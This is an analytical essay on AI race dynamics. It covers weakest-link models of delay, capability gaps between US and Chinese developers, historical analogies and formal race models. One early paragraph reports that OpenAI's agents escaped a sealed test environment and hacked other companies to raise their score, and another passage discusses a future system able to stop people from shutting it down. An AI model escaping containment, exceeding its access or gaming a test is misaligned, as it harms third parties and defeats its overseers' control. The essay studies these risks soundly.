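# How the least cautious developer sets the date of dangerous AI, and when coordination can move it

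## Why the date looks fixed to each developer but not to all of them together

Research on making advanced AI safe has to succeed before somebody builds an AI system dangerous enough to need it. How much time that leaves depends on decisions by the frontier developers, the few companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models. On July 28, 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, about why those decisions are hard to make well. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the world has no technical or governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier.

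*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, in case one ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. By August 2 the list had grown to 1,324 names (Willison, 2026). It included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have a large say over how fast their own companies move. It makes sense for them to ask a government for help only if they think that slowing all the companies would achieve a lot but slowing just one would achieve little. Signing required them to give up almost nothing, so the statement is better evidence of how they see the problem than of what they would sacrifice to solve it.

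### Alignment and its deadline

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even when nobody can check each step. So far, developers have been able to recover from failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test. They got onto the internet and broke into the systems of at least two other companies to raise their score. OpenAI paused its own model training in response, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident was alarming, but people could still stop the system and study what had gone wrong.

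The worry is about a later system capable enough to prevent people from stopping it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a well-known version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first posted in June 2022. He argues that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but that above some level of capability a serious alignment error kills the people who would have learned from it, so they have to get alignment right on the "first critical try".

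The deadline for alignment research is the date when anyone first builds an AI system that could cause a catastrophe if it isn't made safe. A careful company may have a good plan to finish its alignment work in 2032, but the plan won't help if another company builds an unsafe system in 2030.

Researchers disagree about how sharp this deadline is. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, thinks that successive models differ little enough for safeguards to evolve along with them, a view that Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* contrasts with Yudkowsky's. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in a June 2026 interview that Reed summarises that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will still work when AI goes from human level to superintelligence. If Leike is right, developers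 face many small tests instead of one large one, but speed still matters because the safeguards for each model have to be ready when the model is. In a September blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

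### What "someone will build it anyway" can mean

People who say that someone will build dangerous AI anyway might mean that physics and the order in which discoveries become possible fix the date. They might instead mean that no single developer can move the date, or that even all developers acting together could not. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as though it supported another.

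In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest case for nature over choice, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, an ocean apart, both found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. For AI, the three infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

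All of this bears much more on whether a technology arrives than on when. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans and other barriers can delay it. Such a delay matters little to their argument that full automation is coming, but it is nearly everything that matters to someone working to a deadline. Even in their own GPT-4 example, the model arrived two years after it became possible, which is enough time for a lot of alignment research.

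The same gap appears in the industry's more casual fatalism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible", a line that Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* takes as typical of Silicon Valley. In July 2026 he was telling reporters about the need to pace AI, meaning to limit how fast its capabilities improve without halting development. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about whether a technology gets built and the second is about when. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes roughly this reading explicit in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, which describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will sooner or later invent whatever can be invented. That belief counts against an indefinite pause but leaves room for slowing development.

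The claim that no single developer can move the date has better support. A company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and countries may face a similar trade-off if they believe others are not taking comparable measures. Axios reports that US companies and policymakers fear losing the lead in AI to China. Still, the claim is empirical and could be false in a particular case, for example if everyone else copies the methods of the developer that stops.

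Almost nobody argues that the developers could not move the date even if they acted together. But a company tends to assume this without saying so when it treats the other companies' decisions as fixed. Each of those companies treats the first company's decisions as fixed too.

### Delay as a weakest-effort good

Extra time before the deadline is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the supply of a public good need not be the sum of what people contribute. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this with the walls of a city. The city's safety depends on the builders' total effort if the overall strength of one wall matters, on the weakest effort if attackers come over the lowest point, and on the best effort if there are several walls and only the highest one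 matters.

Hirshleifer's own illustration of the weakest-effort case, which Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells, is a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. With *x*ᵢ for the contribution of person *i* and *X* for the protection that everyone gets, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the rule as

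*X* = min *x*ᵢ

Delay follows the same rule, since the deadline arrives as soon as any capable developer goes ahead. Suppose three equally capable developers would wait five years, three years and one year for better evidence that their systems are safe. The world then gets one year. It still gets only one if the most patient developer decides to wait ten years, but it gets two if the least patient decides to wait two. The delay therefore depends on the least cautious capable actor, which is the developer that would go ahead on the weakest evidence of safety among those able to build the dangerous system.

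When one company publishes a good alignment technique, other companies can use it. The supply of safety research therefore mostly depends on something closer to the combined effort of all developers, or the best single effort, than on what the least cautious developer does. A cautious developer can add to that supply by itself, even though delaying its own AI may not delay the date of dangerous AI.

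In Varian's model of a weakest-effort group, each member gains a value *v* if the system holds and bears a cost *c* per unit of effort, so each has a preferred level of effort, which rises with the ratio of *v* to *c*. Nobody wants to exceed their own preferred level, and any effort beyond what the others are making would be wasted. Any common level between zero and the lowest preferred level is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by changing their effort alone.

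For AI, *v* is a developer's stake in avoiding catastrophe and *c* is what it loses in revenue and position by waiting. The developer with the lowest *v*/*c* determines the longest delay that voluntary action can produce. The group can also get stuck at a much shorter delay because each developer expects little from the others. To correct those expectations, developers need to communicate and have ways of checking what others are doing. Extending the longest possible delay requires a change in what the least cautious developer stands to gain or lose. Varian also shows that when members differ in *c*, a weakest-effort system becomes less reliable as it gains members, since each newcomer may have the lowest ratio yet.

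This is somewhat encouraging, because nobody can free ride on other people's efforts when the weakest effort decides the outcome for everyone. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using subjects who moved in turn. Theory predicts the least free riding in weakest-effort games and the most in best-effort games, and their results strongly confirmed it.

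That result may not carry straight over to AI companies, because a developer that goes ahead early may expect to win a market or a war, while an islander with a low dyke wins nothing when the island floods. Brooks raises a different objection to the island story, which is that a nervous inhabitant can stay dry whatever the neighbours do by building a dyke around their whole plot, including the inland side. The equivalent for AI would be defences that work even if somebody else builds a dangerous system. Altman seems to have something like this in mind when he talks about giving society time to "harden" around new capabilities. Such defences could plausibly help against AI-assisted hacking, but they would do little against the kind of system Yudkowsky describes.

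### Yudkowsky's time limit and Grace's reply

*AGI Ruin* gives an early and influential version of the view that the time limit comes from outside. Yudkowsky argues that the world cannot simply decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better), because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. Over time, weaker and weaker actors, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power, also become able to, so in Varian's terms the group keeps gaining members.

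Yudkowsky concludes in *AGI Ruin* that a leading project achieves nothing lasting by building a weak, safe system, since a competitor will build a stronger one six months later. He argues that the project must instead use its AI for a "pivotal" act, one powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe system. He asserts the figures of two years and five actors without deriving them. He does accept that joint action can move the date. If all the powerful actors refrained together, he writes, it "just delays this time limit", and only a worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software would lift it.

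Six months later, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objected to that "just". In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) quotes the passage and describes a habit of treating any force above zero as if it were infinite, so that a delay that can't last forever is counted as no delay at all. Grace thinks a delay of a couple of years would be worth having, because safety researchers would keep working, and public opinion and relations between governments can change a lot in that time.

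Grace argues more broadly that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are weaker than they look. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though no one was trying to hold it back. Grace also argues that if the United States would slow down but for China, as is often claimed, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

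Barnett and colleagues have a decent answer to examples like these. They argue that the real test is a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages and has no substitute. Their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them. Advanced AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like a strep vaccine. So a lot depends on whether a developer expects an advantage from going first, which Grace examines with some small games.

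In all of them two players choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the ordinary arms race nothing else happens. In what Grace calls the suicide race, any building at all destroys everything, and both players lose ten. In between is a game in which any building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. The payoffs to one player are:

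| | Arms race | 50% chance of catastrophe | Suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, a label Axios and Martin both apply to the AI companies. Each player is better off building, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither built. In the suicide race, not building is always the better choice. In the middle game, each player does best by copying the other, which makes the game close to Hirshleifer's weakest-effort case.

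Which of these games the players face depends on *p*, the chance that building ends in catastrophe. Building alone pays 9 − 20*p*, which beats refraining only when *p* is below 45%. When the other player builds, joining in pays −1 − 10*p* against −10 for refraining, so it is the better choice until *p* reaches 90%. Grace stresses that the parameters are made up, so these percentages should not be taken as estimates. If building alone won 30 units instead of 10, for example, the 45% threshold would rise to about 73%.

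The effect of disagreement persists when the numbers change. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 30% and another puts it at 60%. The first will build regardless of what the second does. The second would have been happy to wait, but now expects −7 from building and −10 from refraining, so it builds too. The date is a consequence of the first developer's optimism, but to the second developer it looks like a fact about the world.

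Grace guessed in 2022, admitting to little evidence, that convincing the ten or so most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough to get a decent slowdown. Events tested part of this guess in September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's AI work and xAI all called for slower development within about a day of each other. But Martin wrote that same week that it was unclear how the companies or the government would proceed, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Players in the middle game would behave this way, but players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would also say the same things, and both companies are preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, so either could gain a lot by going ahead alone.

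## Finding out which actor sets the date

The three developers who would wait five years, three years and one year were equally capable. Real developers differ in ability as well as caution. Let *t*ᵢ be the month in which actor *i* could build such a system, and *s*ᵢ the month in which it would accept the evidence that building is safe. It builds once both conditions hold, which means at the later of the two. The deadline *D* is the earliest month this gives for any actor:

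*D* = minᵢ max(*t*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ)

The actor whose month comes first is the binding actor. Suppose there are three of them, counting months from now:

| Actor | Could build (*t*) | Would accept the evidence (*s*) | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| C | 33 | does not wait | 33 |

The deadline is month 33, and C sets it despite being the slowest of the three. A's waiting has already delayed the date by nine months, from month 24.

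Suppose that some of the others agree to wait until month 60. If only B agrees, C still builds in month 33, so there is no delay. If only C agrees, B builds in month 36, which is a delay of 3 months. If both agree, nobody builds until month 60, which is a delay of 27 months. Of those 27 months, 24 depend on B and C both agreeing.

Any capable actor can bring the date forward by itself, as A would if it lost patience. Only the binding actor can delay it alone, and only until the next actor's date. The binding actor isn't necessarily the fastest or the most reckless. If C could not build dangerous AI until month 40, B would set the date at month 36, even though A is faster and C is less careful.

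In practice nobody knows these months exactly, and the uncertainty changes how much a company gains by waiting. Suppose B is equally likely to build in month 30 or month 42, and C, independently, in month 27 or month 39. Their average dates are still 36 and 33, but the deadline is whichever date comes first, and it averages 30.75. B now has a one-in-four chance of being the binding actor, so B waiting alone gains 2.25 months on average instead of nothing. C waiting alone gains 5.25 instead of 3. A company's restraint can therefore be worthwhile even if the company is fairly sure it isn't the binding actor.

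### How far apart the developers are

Nobody can observe *t*ᵢ for a system that doesn't exist yet. The usual shortcut is to measure how far apart the developers' current models are and assume the gap will be about the same when they reach a dangerous one.

The leading American companies are very close together. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As of October 23, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI has also found that the best models with downloadable weights trailed by an average of eight points in 2026, or about four months. At that rate, Google's three-point gap is about six weeks. By November 11, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The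 Epoch Brief*), so the gaps can change a lot within a few weeks.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also matter because publishing the weights hands the model to people whose caution nobody has assessed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each one's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Several earlier flagship models were between two and six months behind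 at release.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, one of the more plausible routes to serious harm. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compared models on a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in July from its own tests of the previous version, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Anthropic model on narrow tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks.

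Most recent estimates put the United States as a whole six to nine months ahead of China. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, estimated about six months in October (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). Dan Wang gave six to nine months in November (Freedom Frequency, *America and China*). These are informed judgements rather than measurements, and some experts disagree. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" (described in Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*). On the Artificial Analysis index, only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI beat Kimi K3. But in cybersecurity tests by the British and American institutes that month, it performed significantly below the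 latest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

China also has dozens of strong developers whose ranking keeps changing, as Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Each has its own *t* and *s*, so the Chinese date in the formula is the earliest among them. An assurance from whichever Chinese company leads this month would be worth little if the next one could build dangerous AI a few weeks later.

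### Why a gap on benchmarks can mislead

Estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of three or more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares that model and others with closed models on another Artificial Analysis index. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commenter also calculated an estimate from Epoch's index, in reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

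| Model | Shorter estimate of lag | Longer estimate of lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | 4–7 months, cybersecurity only (AISI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months, at release of weights (Raschka) | 6 months (reply to Abu Baker) |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on nine public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can tune a model for tests they can see, and public questions also leak into training data by accident. If open-weight developers do more of this, or benefit more from it, public scores will understate the gap. So the private figures are probably closer to the truth, although eight benchmarks isn't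 many.

The size of a lag also depends on the direction in which one measures it. Raschka and Epoch AI look backward, to when the leader had the follower's present ability. For estimating *t*ᵢ, the lead is more useful, meaning the time the follower needs, at its present speed, to reach the leader's present ability. Both can be calculated from figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they had the open models' present ability about 4.4 months ago. The open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, so at that speed they need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present ability. If both trends held, open models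 would catch up in about eleven months. The trends probably won't hold, because some of the followers' speed comes from copying the leaders, and copying gets harder as there is less left to copy.

Unreleased models are a further complication. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a dangerous system is dangerous from the day it exists, not the day its maker starts selling it. If the leader holds each model back for *h* months and the follower holds its own back for *k* months, then

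true lead = measured lag + *h* − *k*

If a leader tests its models internally for four months before release and a follower releases after one month, a measured lag of three months between their releases means they are really six months apart. If the leader became more cautious and released later, the measured gap would shrink even if the follower had not gained on it. The real gap can also be smaller than the measured one, if the follower has models it hasn't released. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that aren't publicly available, so outsiders have limited visibility into what they can do.

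Some of a follower's score may also come from the leader's models. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's technology. Distilling means training a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that this might explain why Kimi K3 did much worse on cyber exploits than on general tests. If so, its general scores overstate what Moonshot could build by itself. For this reason, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. A follower's *t*ᵢ can indeed depend on what the leader does, and we can't tell by how much from a measured lag.

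Benchmarks also measure something different from the ability to build better AI. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing experiments and writing short research reports. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models did well on clearly specified jobs like coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those. A model four months behind on an index can therefore be much further behind in how much it helps its developer with research. The experiment was small, with one attempt per task, but AISI's result with longer simulated attacks supports the same conclusion.

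Computing power may be a better guide to the future gap than benchmarks are. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one and argues that this is America's real edge. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the same advantage in chips produces a growing advantage in speed. On this view, today's six-month lead could grow by the time anyone can build a dangerous system. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep splitting theirs. That would be a big change for China, where dozens of developers currently share its smaller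 supply.

Finally, the deadline depends on when an actor reaches a fixed level of capability, and a follower can reach it while still well behind the leader. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the best closed models, but in a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security patches that had not yet reached users.

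### Putting in today's numbers

The measurements suggest that the three leading American companies are within weeks of each other. The best Chinese developer is probably about six months behind them, but the gap could be three to nine months. Suppose the leader could build a dangerous system in month *T*, its two American rivals in month *T* + 1.5, and the best Chinese developer in month *T* + 6. If none of them would wait, the leader sets the date, and stopping alone would delay it by at most a month and a half. If all three American companies stopped, the date would move back six months, and the Chinese developer would then set it.

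Whether six months is enough depends on how much time safety needs. Abu Baker argues that a slowdown of about a month would not endanger the American lead, so the companies could begin one without an international agreement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concludes that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so a deal with China is probably necessary. The two positions are compatible, because a one-month slowdown could leave the lead safe and still be far too short to get the risk very low.

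All of this assumed that nobody waits, which is a guess about *s*ᵢ. Nobody measures *s*ᵢ the way Raschka and Epoch AI measure lags. Companies make statements about it, but these are hard to turn into dates. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Anthropic's Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He gives a condition for stopping but doesn't specify what evidence would meet it or how long Anthropic would then wait. A developer also has reasons to overstate its patience to regulators and understate it to investors.

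People who worry about losing the lead usually assume, without saying so, that *s*ᵢ is zero for every Chinese developer. They may be right, but a benchmark lag isn't evidence for this because it measures only ability. If they are wrong, the error could matter more than any of the differences in the table. If every Chinese developer would wait for better evidence, the three American companies could gain much more than six months by stopping together.

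### The German bomb

American and British scientists made a mistake of this sort during the Second World War. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who later worked on the Allied bomb did so because they feared that Hitler would get one first.

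The German army started a uranium programme in 1939, but by early 1942 its weapons office had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of most of the research. Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that June, and the Germans carried on with a modest effort aimed mainly at building a reactor. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project two months later. The project spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, racing a competitor that had already scaled back. In the spring of 1945 Heisenberg's last experimental reactor still could not sustain a chain reaction.

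The Americans feared that Germany's *t* in the formula was close to their own or earlier, but it was actually well after the end of the war. The United States was the binding actor all along. The Soviet Union was the next country to test a bomb, in August 1949, and it had help from stolen American designs. If the Americans had decided to stop, the first bomb would probably have come at least four years later.

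This doesn't mean the Americans were wrong to start. In 1942 they knew little about the German programme, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was about the worst outcome they could imagine. The German threat became a weaker reason to race after November 1944, when Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around the end of that year, after learning that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone followed. The project had acquired other purposes by then, including the war against Japan, and its scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Better information about a rival arrived in time to change the decision but had very little effect.

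Underestimating a rival is just as possible. In September 1949, about three weeks after the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that they would most probably have one in mid-1953.

Either mistake could happen with China today. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. If so, an American company that assumes they are all racing to build the same system may put their *t* too early, as the Allies did with Germany. But a developer's present priorities are a weak guide to what it would do once someone else had shown that such a system works. Stalin turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

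## What formal models say about the number of actors, their caution and their information

The formula for the deadline treats each actor's caution as fixed. In practice, how long a developer waits depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, so one developer's restraint might make the others more careful or more reckless. Researchers have modeled this mathematically since at least 2013. Most of the models give pessimistic results for voluntary restraint, but those results depend heavily on a few assumptions.

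### Cutting corners to finish first

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). This *s* is not the month *s*ᵢ in the formula for the deadline. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, because the AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

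A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters relative to taking fewer precautions. If μ is 10, a team that gives up all its precautions gains one point in a contest where two teams' capabilities typically differ by about three.

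Suppose there are two teams, neither knows anything about either team's capability, and both choose the same *s*. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *se*, and the team gains ε*se*/μ from the extra wins. But the wins it would have had anyway are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

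*s* = μ / (2*e*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses *s* = ½ and the race ends in disaster half the time.

With *n* teams, the 2 in the formula becomes *n*. Each team wins one time in *n*, so it loses less by making its own victories riskier. Five teams would choose *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%. Since *s* depends on *n* multiplied by *e*, halving the enmity increases safety as much as halving the number of teams. With two teams and *e* = ½, both choose complete safety.

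This calculation assumes that the teams choose at the same time. If μ and *e* are both 1 again and one of the two teams can bind itself in advance to complete safety, the other's best reply is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it no longer has to take as much risk to win. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The team that bound itself wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its wins are now safe. So unilateral restraint works in this model, provided it is binding. If the team could go back on its word, it would cut its safety to about 0.70 once the other had settled on 0.82. The other would then respond, and both would end up back at 0.5.

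Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach similar conclusions with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

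### Knowing where rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is about information. They solve their model for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that each know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
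| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = ½ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so the race is dangerous mainly when every team is weak. Adding teams can then make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win. But with full enmity, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 7, where the risk is already only 2 or 3%.

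When all information is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so it takes as many precautions as its lead allows. On this account, the three leading American companies are in a bad position, because they are within weeks of each other and everyone can look up their scores.

The result depends on the highest score winning for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If the two sides' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

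1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where e is the mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a more decisive race is usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In their main simulation the switch comes at *m* = 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that the gap is large, so that nobody needs to cut corners, outweighs the danger of discovering that it is small.

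Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two events from October 1957. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the United States, which could not check, built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and found that the Soviet Union had 4. Also in October 1957, the Soviets launched Sputnik, a real and public achievement that started a space race between two countries only four months apart. The model accounts for both events, but the paper gives one historical case for each combination of gap and secrecy, which is too few to test it.

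Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works and high when they are improving one they have already found. AI development now seems closer to the second case, so publishing everyone's capabilities could backfire unless something else restrains the companies.

However, a race can be more dangerous when one side is behind than when the two are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win and also more likely to cause a disaster. If hostility is moderate or the state that is behind has little chance of winning, that state waits until it catches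 up. But if hostility is high and the state that is behind is fairly capable, it deploys the most powerful version, because that is its only way to win. It would be more careful if it drew level. If this is right, a Chinese developer six months behind could be more reckless than one that had caught up, and an American effort to widen the gap slightly could make a disaster more likely.

Some experimental evidence supports the point about followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development. The researchers had also planned to compare different levels of risk, but the data didn't support the difference they were looking for. The players were not running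 companies or countries, so I would not rely heavily on this result, but it at least shows the pattern in people as well as in formal models.

### Going ahead by mistake

The actors in all these models are rivals, but an actor can also set the date by an honest mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group whose members care only about the common good, and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. Suppose the step is unsafe and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

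This is the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. Here the actor that goes ahead tends to be whoever most underestimated the danger. Suppose the true risk is 20% and developers' estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lowest of five estimates will be about 8% on average, and the lowest of ten about 5%. Adding developers therefore brings the deadline forward even if every newcomer is as careful and competent as the rest.

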